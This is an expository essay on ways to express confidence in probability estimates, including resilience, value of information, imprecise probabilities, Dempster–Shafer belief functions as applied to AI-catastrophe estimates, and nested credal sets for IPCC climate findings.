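Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, found a measure that doesn't require chances. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl 2013), which dates from 1987, builds on de Finetti's suggestion that people feel unsure of a probability when it depends on something they don't yet know. Pearl calls the unknown factors *contingencies*. Someone might think that a coin minted in a dishonest gambler's basement has an 80 per cent chance of being fair, a 10 per cent chance of being biased so that it lands heads with probability 0.6, and a 10 per cent chance of being equally biased towards tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5, and the variance in the probability of heads across the contingencies is 0.002. For an ordinary coin, the credence is the same but the variance is close to zero.

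The contingencies can also be ordinary facts. In an example that Pearl takes from de Finetti, a fan's probability that a football team will win depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry, and whether the players get a bonus. The probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across the eight combinations, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.078. When the fan hears that the star will play and that the weather report favours a wet field by 4 to 1, the mean rises to 0.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063.

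The spread follows from the same model that produces the 0.53, so Pearl concluded that a separate layer of second-order probabilities adds nothing. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) develops the idea for computer programs that reason with probabilities, and treats higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations derived from the original model. An orthodox Bayesian can therefore accept resilience as a second rating.

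### Paying to find out

Hill notes that Keynes found the role of weight in choice "highly perplexing". The statistician I. J. Good gave a partial answer in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), which is about whether to gather more evidence before acting.

Suppose that a failure of the wall would cost the town 100 units, and that bracing it would cost 15 and make it safe. With a credence of 0.10 in failure, the expected loss is 10 without bracing, so the town should leave the wall alone. A test of the concrete could change that:

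| Credence after the test | Expected loss without bracing | Loss with bracing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 15 | Leave it |
| 0.19 | 19 | 15 | Brace it |
| 0.09 | 9 | 15 | Leave it |
| 0.11 | 11 | 15 | Leave it |

If the test is equally likely to move the credence to 0.01 or 0.19, the town's expected loss is 1 in the first case and 15 in the second, an average of 8. Without the test, its expected loss is 10, so the test is worth 2 units. A test that could only move the credence to 0.09 or 0.11 is worth nothing, because the town would leave the wall alone either way.

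Good proved the general result. For possible results *e* and options *f*,

Σ_*e* P(*e*) × max_*f* EU(*f* | *e*) ≥ max_*f* EU(*f*)

On the left, the person learns the result and then picks the best option, and on the right she picks without learning anything. The left side cannot be smaller, since after any result she can still take the option she would have chosen without it. It is larger if some result with positive probability would make a different option strictly better. The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that the person updates by conditioning, and that learning the result does not affect what happens.

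When a credence has low resilience, research may therefore be worth its cost, but a policymaker also needs to know how close the credence is to the break-even point, where the decision changes. For bracing the wall, that point is 0.15. If bracing cost only 10.5 units, the break-even point would be 0.105, and even the test that moves the credence to 0.09 or 0.11 would be worth a quarter of a unit.

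Pearl quotes a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a specialist clinic has a 10 per cent chance of stomach cancer, judging only by how common the disease is there. The doctor may reasonably want to ask many more questions before deciding on an endoscopy. After the questions, the figure may still be 10 per cent, but the doctor may now reasonably go ahead, because nothing else the patient could say would change it much. By reporting low confidence in the first figure and high confidence in the second, the doctor would indicate whether more questions were worth asking before deciding.

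None of this gives Anna a reason to prefer one urn when she must bet at once. Resilience does make a difference if she can see one more draw before choosing a colour to bet on. She should then choose the first urn, even though she knows less about it, because a draw from it will leave her with a credence of 0.6 in whichever colour she sees. A £1 bet on that colour would be worth 60p, compared with 50p for the second urn.

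### Expecting to change one's mind

Resilience concerns how far a credence might move. A Bayesian can't also expect it to move in a particular direction on average. Let *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ be the possible results of a study, exactly one of which will occur. Someone who updates by conditioning will have the credence P(*H* | *E*ᵢ) if the result is *E*ᵢ, so the expected value of her future credence is

Σ P(*E*ᵢ) × P(*H* | *E*ᵢ) = Σ P(*H* and *E*ᵢ) = P(*H*)

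The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because *H* can be true only together with one of the results. Today's credence therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's, as in the wall example, where 0.01 and 0.19 average 0.10.

A scientist who said "10 per cent, low confidence, and I expect to revise it down" would be incoherent if she meant that she expects her future credence to average less than 10 per cent. If she expects it to average 7 per cent, her credence should already be 7 per cent. Otherwise she will pay £10 today for a ticket that pays £100 if the event occurs, even though she expects to value the ticket at £7 next month.

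She might only mean that the figure will probably go down, which is coherent. Suppose she gives a 90 per cent probability to a reassuring result that would take her to 0.05, and a 10 per cent probability to an alarming one that would take her to 0.55. Her expected credence is then 0.045 + 0.055 = 0.10, the same as her current credence. Tests for rare faults are often like this, usually lowering the credence a little and occasionally raising it a lot. Someone who expects to forget evidence or panic at a headline may also expect her credence to drift, but then she expects not to update by conditioning.

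### When more evidence makes a credence less resilient

Suppose the first ten balls drawn from a third urn are all black. With a uniform prior, Anna's credence that the next is black is 11/12, and her distribution for the proportion of black balls has a variance of 0.0059. The eleventh ball is white. She now has more evidence, but the variance has risen to 0.0093, and she expects the next draw to move her credence by about 0.019, up from about 0.012.

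Keynes assumed that weight always grows with relevant evidence. If he was right, resilience and weight are different things, but several philosophers have concluded that he was wrong about weight. Peden reports Jochen Runde's argument that new evidence can show that our evidence is more limited than we had thought. For example, someone who relies on several studies of a medicine and then learns that the researchers invented them has gained relevant evidence but now has much less to go on.

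In an example from Brian Weatherson, which Peden also describes, you are playing poker against Lydia. Before looking at her, you can calculate the probability that she holds a straight flush. 40 of the 2,598,960 possible hands are straight flushes, so it is about 1 in 65,000. Then you notice her expression and tone of voice, and remember how she has bluffed in the past. All of this is relevant, but you are now much less sure what probability to give. Peden adds a case in which you know that 10 of the 100 tickets in an urn are blue, and then learn that the draw will be from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets could be anywhere between 20 and 100 per cent.

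Weatherson and Peden think that in these cases a precise probability is replaced by a vague one. An orthodox Bayesian would say that the credence stays precise but becomes less resilient. She can also explain why Keynes's assumption seemed natural. For a fixed quantity, such as the proportion of black balls in an urn, the expected variance after new evidence is never greater than the variance before it. Evidence therefore narrows opinions on average, and widens them only when it is surprising, as the white ball was.

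Peden thinks that "quantity of evidence" can mean either the number of relevant facts a person has or how much she can learn about the claim from those facts together, and that Keynes meant the second. An IPCC confidence level also seems closer to the second, since a new study that contradicts the old ones can lower it. Such a study would often lower a rating based on resilience too, but it would raise one based on the number of studies.

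A harder problem is that a credence can be resilient for bad reasons. Savage told Popper that evidence does not affect the opinions of someone who gives an untested coin a probability of 1/4 for two heads in a row, 1/8 for three, and so on. That rigidity is approximately justified after a million tosses, but not before any. The credence in heads is equally resilient in both cases, so "50 per cent, high confidence" might be reported by someone who has investigated thoroughly or by someone with a closed mind. Resilience measures the weight of evidence only if the person's starting credences were reasonable, and the rating cannot show that they were.

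### Which evidence counts

How resilient a credence is depends on the evidence one has in mind. Pearl repeats a warning from de Finetti that someone who chooses the contingencies cleverly can produce any degree of confidence. If the contingencies include facts that settle the question, every credence of 0.10 will end up at 0 or 1, with the same variance of 0.09, so these credences will not differ in confidence. With enough detail about how a thumb flicks a coin, even the credence in heads on an ordinary toss would swing between 0 and 1.

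Counting only the evidence that one is likely to get is the right choice for deciding whether to do more research, but it does not measure how good the present evidence is. Pearl imagines a patient at the same clinic who refuses to answer any questions, so the doctor is certain that no interview will change the 10 per cent. By this standard the doctor should be very confident in the figure, despite knowing less about this patient than about one who has talked for an hour.

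Pearl's solution is to count the direct causes of the event and of whatever the person has already observed, and to leave out the event's effects. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would raise the credence in heads to 1, but nobody becomes less confident in the 50 per cent credence on learning that the bell exists. Pearl leaves out the bell because its ringing would be an effect of the toss, but counts the possibility that someone loaded the coin, because loading would be a cause.

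This gives the intuitive verdict in both cases, but the rating would no longer summarize credences alone. Pearl notes that people can represent the same probabilities with different causal diagrams, which will give different levels of confidence. Two experts who agree on every credence could therefore give different ratings. For a practical report, it may be simpler to say how far a figure is expected to move in response to specified evidence. "We would expect this figure to move by about 5 percentage points by the next assessment" has a definite meaning, and readers can later check whether the report's forecasts of this kind are accurate.

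### Stating resilience instead of a range

Gregory Lewis proposed something like this in a July 2020 EA Forum post, *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. People who are unsure of an estimate often make it vague by saying "roughly 10 per cent" or "fairly unlikely". Lewis thinks they should give their exact figure and add how much they would expect it to change. Someone might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12 per cent and add that five more hours of work would typically shift the estimate by 6 percentage points. Or they could give a range in which they expect a panel of expert forecasters' estimate to fall.

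Lewis's main reason is that rounding discards information. Rounding 12 per cent to 10 changes the figure by a sixth, and the error carries over into any calculation that uses it. He cites research in which rounding forecasts to seven levels reduced everyone's accuracy. Rounding to the nearest 10 per cent measurably reduced accuracy only for the best forecasters, but Lewis suspects that the others also lost some accuracy, though too little to detect.

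Such a statement is coherent only if the expected value of the revised estimate equals the current estimate. One of Lewis's examples is an estimate of 0.37 that an hour's thought might move up or down by a factor of 2. If doubling and halving were equally probable, the expected value would be about 0.46, so halving must be twice as probable as doubling. An hour's thought, unlike a new study, would not change an ideal Bayesian's estimate, because she has already drawn every conclusion that follows from her evidence. Ordinary people have not, so their estimates can change without new facts, and Lewis's version of resilience includes these changes.

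Some readers of the post worried that someone in a pub who hears "12.4 per cent" might assume the speaker is an expert, since few other people would be so exact, and miss the qualification that follows. Lewis replied that listeners will anchor on whatever number they hear, so the speaker might as well give the most accurate one, though he accepted that a round figure is sometimes better for a particular audience. Another reader asked whether people who are good at estimating probabilities are also good at estimating how far those probabilities will move, which may take separate practice.

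Other readers defended ranges. One said that by "30 to 50 per cent" he usually means an 80 per cent interval for the credence he would have after thinking for longer, which is compatible with having an exact credence now. Such a range already states how resilient the credence is, in fewer words. Another made the more basic objection that nobody can justify 12 per cent over 11 or 13, so the exact figure is arbitrary however carefully one describes its resilience. If that is right, the person has no single credence, and the range describes what they believe now.

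## Confidence as a range: imprecise probabilities and belief functions

Supporters of *imprecise probability* think that when evidence is thin, a person should often hold a range of probabilities instead of a single credence. A wider range would then express lower confidence, so nobody would need a separate rating.

Elga (2010) argues against this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but first illustrates its appeal with an example in which a stranger pulls toothpaste and a jellyfish out of a bag. Credences of 54, 91 and 18 per cent that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary, so a range such as "somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent" is a tempting answer. A cleverer onlooker could do no better, because she would know just as little about what strangers carry in their bags.

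### Sets of probability functions

A *credal set* is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief. The *lower probability* of a claim *A* is the smallest probability that any function in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

lower P(*A*) = min *p*(*A*)

upper P(*A*) = max *p*(*A*) = 1 − lower P(not-*A*)

When a person learns something, they condition every function in the set on it. The set contains more information than the ranges do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where the ranges for heads and tails may both be 0 to 1, but the two probabilities add up to 1 in every function.

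The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least she would sell one for. The onlooker with a range of 10 to 80 per cent buys toothpaste tickets at 10p or less, sells them at 80p or more, and otherwise declines. She would pay up to 20p for the opposite ticket, so nobody can sell her the pair, which always pays £1, for more than 30p. Nobody can use these prices to guarantee her a loss, and in that sense her range is coherent.

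The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished people who have an exact credence that nobody has managed to measure from people who have no exact credence. The IPCC's likelihood terms cover both. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so an author with a precise credence of 0.8 can truthfully use it. So can an author with a credal set, if every function in the set gives the finding at least that probability.

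If the authors' belief is a range, they could express doubts about the evidence by widening it. Instead of giving ECS a 5 per cent probability of exceeding 5°C, with medium confidence, they might have said 2 to 10 per cent (an invented range). They could not express complete ignorance this way, because no likelihood term stands for 0 to 100 per cent.

### Why a number can say too much

Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and Joyce all argue that belief should be only as definite as the evidence. In passages that Elga quotes, Levi says that a precise judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and Walley calls lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce adds that evidence that favours neither side is no reason to give both sides equal probabilities.

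An orthodox Bayesian may reply that one suspends judgement by having a credence of 1/2. One difficulty is that this credence commits her to bets. If a bet has an expected value of *e*, the other side has an expected value of −*e*, so she must always find at least one side acceptable.

It is also unclear which claims should get the 1/2. Suppose a scientist knows only that ice in a certain cloud takes between 30 and 60 minutes to fall one kilometre, a speed of 1 to 2 kilometres an hour. If she treats all speeds in that range as equally probable, the probability that the fall takes more than 40 minutes is 1/2, because the speed would have to be below 1.5 kilometres an hour. If she treats all durations as equally probable, it is 2/3. If she instead uses the set of all probability functions over the possible speeds, the claim gets a range of 0 to 1 whether she describes the fall by speed or by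 duration. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defends ranges because precise credences handle suspended judgement badly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the general form of this argument.

Ranges can also arise from precise numbers. If all you know about the two sea walls is that each has a 10 per cent probability of failing, the probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. In general,

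max{0, *p*(*A*) + *p*(*B*) − 1} ≤ *p*(*A* and *B*) ≤ min{*p*(*A*), *p*(*B*)}

The insurer who is ruined by two failures then has an expected loss of between 20 and 100 units. Ben and Clara each arrived at one figure because they had opinions about the concrete. Someone without such opinions would have to invent an assumption about whether the walls' failures are related to arrive at one.

The argument from choice uses another of Ellsberg's examples. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With precise probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, the first preference requires *r* > *b* and the second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probability function satisfies both. A credal set in which red has probability 1/3 and blue ranges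 from 0 to 2/3 allows both preferences if the person judges each bet by its lowest expected value. This supports using credal sets only if the preferences are reasonable, which the orthodox Bayesian denies.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that nobody can say how a person with a range should act. Suppose that you care only about money and that your probability for rain tomorrow is 10 to 80 per cent. You know that someone will offer you Bet A and then, straight afterwards, Bet B:

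| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it is irrational to refuse both. Nobody with a precise credence would refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking if your credence is below 60 per cent and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40 per cent. But if your credence ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet has positive expected value on some functions in your set and negative expected value on others. It seems natural to say that you may then refuse either bet, which implies that you may refuse both.

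Elga considers several replies. One is to bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45 per cent. You would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, but if your evidence is too poor to justify a credence of 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify that price. Another is that refusing Bet A narrows your range to 60 to 80 per cent, so that you go on to accept Bet B. But refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather. A third is that a person who refuses Bet A must plan to accept Bet B and stick to the plan. In response, Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Her payoffs from Bet B are the same whether or not she was offered Bet A earlier, so he thinks the earlier offer cannot change what she should do.

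Elga (2012) later withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He accepts Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich's point that you will take both bets if you look ahead and follow maximin expected utility, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. If you take Bet A, you will take Bet B too, because a certain $5 beats Bet A's lowest expected value of −$5. If you refuse Bet A, you will refuse Bet B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. Since $5 is better than nothing, you take both.

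Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, which, by Good's theorem, an orthodox Bayesian would never do. The rule suits people who want protection against the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related method to AI agents, which evaluate their choices by the lowest expectation over a set of models.

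Seamus Bradley (not Hill's co-author, Richard Bradley) and Steele defend ranges more directly in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014). They argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think even rules that permit refusing both bets are legitimate, and Levi had already accepted that consequence for his own rule. It is harder to believe that refusing both is legitimate for someone who knows both offers in advance and wants only money. Elga's example is best read as a constraint on rules of choice, which maximin expected utility meets. It leaves open whether a range can be the right response to the evidence.

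### White's coin

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White raised an objection about what happens when people whose credences are ranges learn something. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* describes the case. Anna has no idea whether some claim *X* is true, so her range for it is 0 to 1. Jack, who knows whether *X* is true, paints over both sides of a fair coin. He writes whichever is true, "*X*" or "not-*X*", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Before the toss, Anna's credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with "*X*" facing up.

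Anna now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if *X* is true. Take a function in her set that gave *X* a probability of *x*, and treated *X* as independent of the toss. Its new probability for heads is

½*x* / (½*x* + ½(1 − *x*)) = *x*

Since *x* takes every value from 0 to 1, Anna's credence in heads has widened from exactly 1/2 to that whole range. If "not-*X*" had come up, each function would have given heads a probability of 1 − *x*, so the range would again be 0 to 1. This widening is called *dilation*.

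White finds it absurd that the toss should widen Anna's credence about a fair coin to the range 0 to 1. He also appeals to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which a person who knows what her rational future credence will be should adopt it now. Anna knows that her range will be 0 to 1 however the coin lands, so by Reflection it should be 0 to 1 already, even though she knows the coin is fair.

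Joyce replied in the same year that dilation is unavoidable for anyone who accepts imprecise probabilities, and that it is harmless. The range for heads looks the same after either outcome, but it represents different beliefs. The functions that favoured *X* come to favour heads if "*X*" comes up and tails if "not-*X*" does. A function with *x* = 0.9 moves its credence in heads to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. So every function in the set satisfies the rule that today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's.

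Topey doubts that the difference between the two states matters. He imagines a man who can't remember who came to his party and has a credence of 0.3 that Amanda did. Tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Either report would raise his credence about Amanda to 0.5, but the two reports would affect his other beliefs differently. Topey thinks the man should move to 0.5 now, despite those differences. He also argues that Joyce's reply implies that Anna originally had different attitudes to *X* and not-*X*, although she was equally ignorant about both.

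Joyce seems right that a credal set contains more than a range for each claim. But this doesn't help someone who wants to use the range as a confidence rating. Readers of a report would see "50 per cent" before the toss and "0 to 100 per cent" after it, whichever side came up, and would reasonably conclude that its authors had lost some evidence.

### Starting from total ignorance

Someone who begins with a range of 0 to 1 can never leave it, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Let *H* be the claim that ECS is below 2°C, and suppose again that each new result is nine times as probable if *H* is false as if it is true. A function that gives *H* a probability of 0 or 1 will still give it that probability after any number of results, and the other functions will still cover every value in between.

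Walley accepted the result. A person who starts with no opinion at all has nothing to learn with, he thought, but someone whose range is only slightly narrower can reach sensible conclusions. The upper probability of *H* falls as follows:

| Starting range for *H* | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.917 | 0.550 | 0.120 |
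| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.925 | 0.578 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This works, but the answer after three results depends heavily on whether the range started at 0.99 or 0.999, and a person who knows almost nothing has no reason to prefer one to the other. Setting the endpoints therefore requires the kind of arbitrary choice that ranges were meant to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possible repair: removing functions that gave very low probability to what happened. That would eliminate the functions that change least in response to evidence, but nobody has fully worked out the rule.

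### What the width leaves out

Kyburg, a pioneer of imprecise probability, proposed using the width of a range to measure the weight of evidence. In the version Peden defends, the weight is 1 − (upper − lower), so an exact probability has a weight of 1 and a range of 0 to 1 has a weight of 0. In his example of the blue tickets, the probability changes from exactly 10 per cent to a range of 20 to 100 per cent, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.2.

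The measure gives an odd result when one witness says that a coin favours heads and another, equally reliable, says that it favours tails. You have more evidence than before they spoke, but your range may be wide. This is a problem for a measure of how much evidence there is. It may be less of a problem for the IPCC, which also lowers its confidence when the evidence conflicts. White's coin is a problem for both, because Anna's weight for heads drops from 1 to 0 even though her evidence doesn't conflict.

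Hill objects instead that representing belief with a single credal set is "an all-or-nothing affair". Such a set cannot represent someone whose credence is 1/2 for both of Anna's urns but who has much less confidence in it for the urn with only two draws. If every function in the set gives 1/2 for the small sample, she holds that judgement just as she does for the large sample. If the functions give probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, she no longer holds the judgement at all.

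One could add a best guess to the set and report "50 per cent, range 1 to 99". The philosopher Aidan Lyon has proposed such a model, though how to interpret it remains an open question. Hill's solution is to use several sets, one inside another.

Ranges are also harder to check against outcomes. Some scoring rules give forecasters with precise credences their best expected score only if they report what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no single-number score does this for ranges. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) adapts scoring rules to take account of every distribution in the forecaster's set. Until there is an accepted method, it will be hard to tell a forecaster with good reasons for a wide range from one who is just avoiding being wrong.

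### Belief and plausibility

*Dempster–Shafer theory* also gives a claim two numbers, but it builds them from the evidence for and against the claim. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends the theory for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. The brief starts with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and don't know what is on the others.

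The *belief* in a star is 1/6, because you know of one side that has one. Its *plausibility* is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too. If someone asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, the proportion among the sides you have seen. Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. For the die the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and in general

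belief = *C*

plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

For one yes-or-no claim, this is equivalent to a credal set with a lower probability of *C* and an upper probability of 1 − *N*. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes many models of uncertainty as credal sets with additional structure. The theories differ when people combine evidence from different sources, and Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may then no longer bound a probability.

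Lohn applies the triplets to a probability of 0.25 for AI-caused extinction by 2100, given by a group of people concerned about the risk. This figure could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance and a plausibility of only 0.25, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way and a plausibility of 0.997. Lohn counts both as a probability of 0.25, but thinks policymakers should interpret them very differently. He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

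The same method can show where two people disagree. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 0.001 for a sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and 0.25 for a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, but they differ over how much evidence there is against it.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. The conclusion their combined evidence supports depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent.

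If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and plausibility is 1. The remaining 0.32 is belief in catastrophe, which is higher than either original belief because there are two weak reasons to expect a catastrophe and none against.

If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so the belief is 0.03 and the plausibility is 0.32.

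Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30 per cent reliable and assigns the rest to ignorance:

| What the remainder means | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Certainty against | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

The same two opening figures have led to beliefs ranging from 0.03 to 0.32, which is a good reason to ask experts what they mean.

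The 0.042 is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats anything under 50 per cent as evidence against catastrophe. An orthodox Bayesian who started at 50 per cent would get the same answer. But suppose both experts started at 5 per cent, and independent evidence raised one to 15 per cent and the other to 20. Each would then have found evidence for catastrophe, and conditioning on all of it would give about 46 per cent. The 0.042 should therefore be treated with caution, because the triplets don't record where the experts started.

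Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which multiplies the square roots of their figures and rescales the results. For the experts with 30 per cent reliability it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The combined belief of 0.052 lies between their individual beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06. People who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so logarithmic pooling probably suits them better.

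### Where the brief goes wrong

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula *C*/(*C* + *N*), which ignores *I*. This is why he can treat [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] as the same probability. For the expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 1, even though the expert has only a little evidence for it, none against it and a great deal of ignorance.

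In Philippe Smets's version of the theory, a person who has to bet divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes, so the probability is *C* + *I*/2. This still gives 0.25 for the first triplet, but it gives 0.499 for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In a footnote, Lohn says that from a Bayesian perspective ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. Combining that prior, [0.5, 0.5, 0], with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] by Dempster's rule also gives about 0.50, not the 0.25 that Lohn's formula gives.

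The formula makes some sense for dice. If you have seen four sides of a 1,000-sided die, and one of them has a star, the triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. If the four sides are a fair sample, 0.25 is a reasonable estimate, though someone who initially treats every proportion of stars as equally probable would say 1/3. But what experts know about AI is not a random sample of what there is to know, so nothing justifies extending the ratio of 1 to 3 to the other 99.6 per cent. Splitting that 99.6 per cent equally is also just a convention. If low confidence means a triplet like this one, it does not determine a probability, and the expert would have to supply one separately.

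Lohn also acknowledges that the rules for combining evidence can give very different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that no rule is always right. The best-known paradox is Lotfi Zadeh's. One doctor is 99 per cent certain that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1 per cent to a brain tumour. Another is 99 per cent certain of concussion and also assigns 1 per cent to a tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and gives the tumour a belief of 100 per cent, while Yager's rule assigns almost everything to ignorance. Lohn accepts that belief estimates may also be less accurate than probabilities, because experts have had less practice at making them, but his main aim is clearer communication.

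Lohn notes that Pearl, a frequent critic of belief functions, agreed that they offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the 1990 paper that Lohn quotes, Pearl argued that they represent incomplete knowledge poorly and that beliefs updated by their rules are not a sound basis for decisions. On Pearl's interpretation, the belief in a claim is the probability that the evidence proves it. If a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the belief in his guilt is 0.8 and the belief in his innocence is 0, because even an unreliable witness may have named the right man. A jury needs the probability that Mustard did it, which also depends on how often unreliable witnesses are right.

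The town with the sea wall has the same problem. It should brace the wall if the probability of failure is above 0.15. If engineers report a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997, the town learns that they know very little about the wall, but it still has to decide whether to brace it.

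## Confidence as a ranking of probability statements: Hill, Bradley and Helgeson

Three findings about ECS in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, from 2013, create a puzzle that several nested sets can solve and a single set cannot:

- ECS is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- ECS is extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence).
- ECS is very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

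If what follows from a finding deserves at least as much confidence as the finding itself, the IPCC's findings give two confidence levels for ECS values above 6°C. The third finding gives these values a probability of at most 10 per cent, with medium confidence. The first finding, made with high confidence, is that ECS is "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, which leaves at most 34 per cent for everything outside that range. On the IPCC's scale that is "unlikely", whose upper limit is 33 per cent. It follows that ECS is unlikely to be above 6°C, with high confidence.

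The puzzle also arises when "very unlikely to be above 6°C" is restated as the equivalent "very likely to be 6°C or below". The IPCC had only medium confidence in this claim, whose range includes all the low and middle values, but high confidence in its other findings about those values.

Authors could avoid the clash by giving every finding about ECS the same confidence level, but then they couldn't report that they know more about low values than about high ones. Readers could also avoid it by not applying a finding's confidence level to the finding's consequences, which would prevent them from using the level in further reasoning.

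Bradley and colleagues attach confidence to a probability statement, not to an event. "The probability that ECS exceeds 6°C is below 10 per cent" is a stronger statement than "the probability that ECS exceeds 6°C is below 33 per cent". An author can have medium confidence in the stronger statement and high confidence in the weaker one, just as someone may be fairly sure that a stranger is under 40 and very sure that he is under 60. Hill therefore recommends that authors state a likelihood first and then rate their confidence in it.

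### From one set to several

One can treat a probability statement as the set of probability functions it is true of. A person with a single credal set holds a statement if it is true of every function in that set. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares the functions to members of a committee that endorses only what all its members accept.

To represent degrees of confidence, Hill enlarges the committee in stages, from the leading scientists to all full professors, all active researchers, and finally the whole scientific community. The community holds a statement with limited confidence if only the leading scientists agree on it, and with high confidence if everyone does. A *confidence ranking* is a family of credal sets nested like these groups. Larger sets represent higher levels of confidence, and fewer statements are true of every probability function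 in them.

Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with the probability that it will rain tomorrow:

| Set | Probability of rain | Probabilities added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| *L*₀ | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 |
| *L*₁ | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.4 and 0.6–0.7 |
| *L*₂ | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9 |
| All functions | 0–1 | 0–0.1 and 0.9–1 |

The last column is a *confidence partition*, which divides all the probability functions into groups *P*₀, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, from most to least plausible. It contains the same information as the nested sets, because each can be worked out from the other:

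*P*₀ = *L*₀, and *P*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ − *L*ᵢ₋₁ for later groups

*L*ᵢ = *P*₀ ∪ *P*₁ ∪ … ∪ *P*ᵢ

The forecaster's confidence in a statement depends on the largest set in which it is true for every function. "The probability of rain is at least 30 per cent" is true for every function in *L*₁ but not for every function in *L*₂, so she holds it with the confidence corresponding to *L*₁. "Rain is more likely than not" is false for some functions even in *L*₀, so she doesn't hold it at all.

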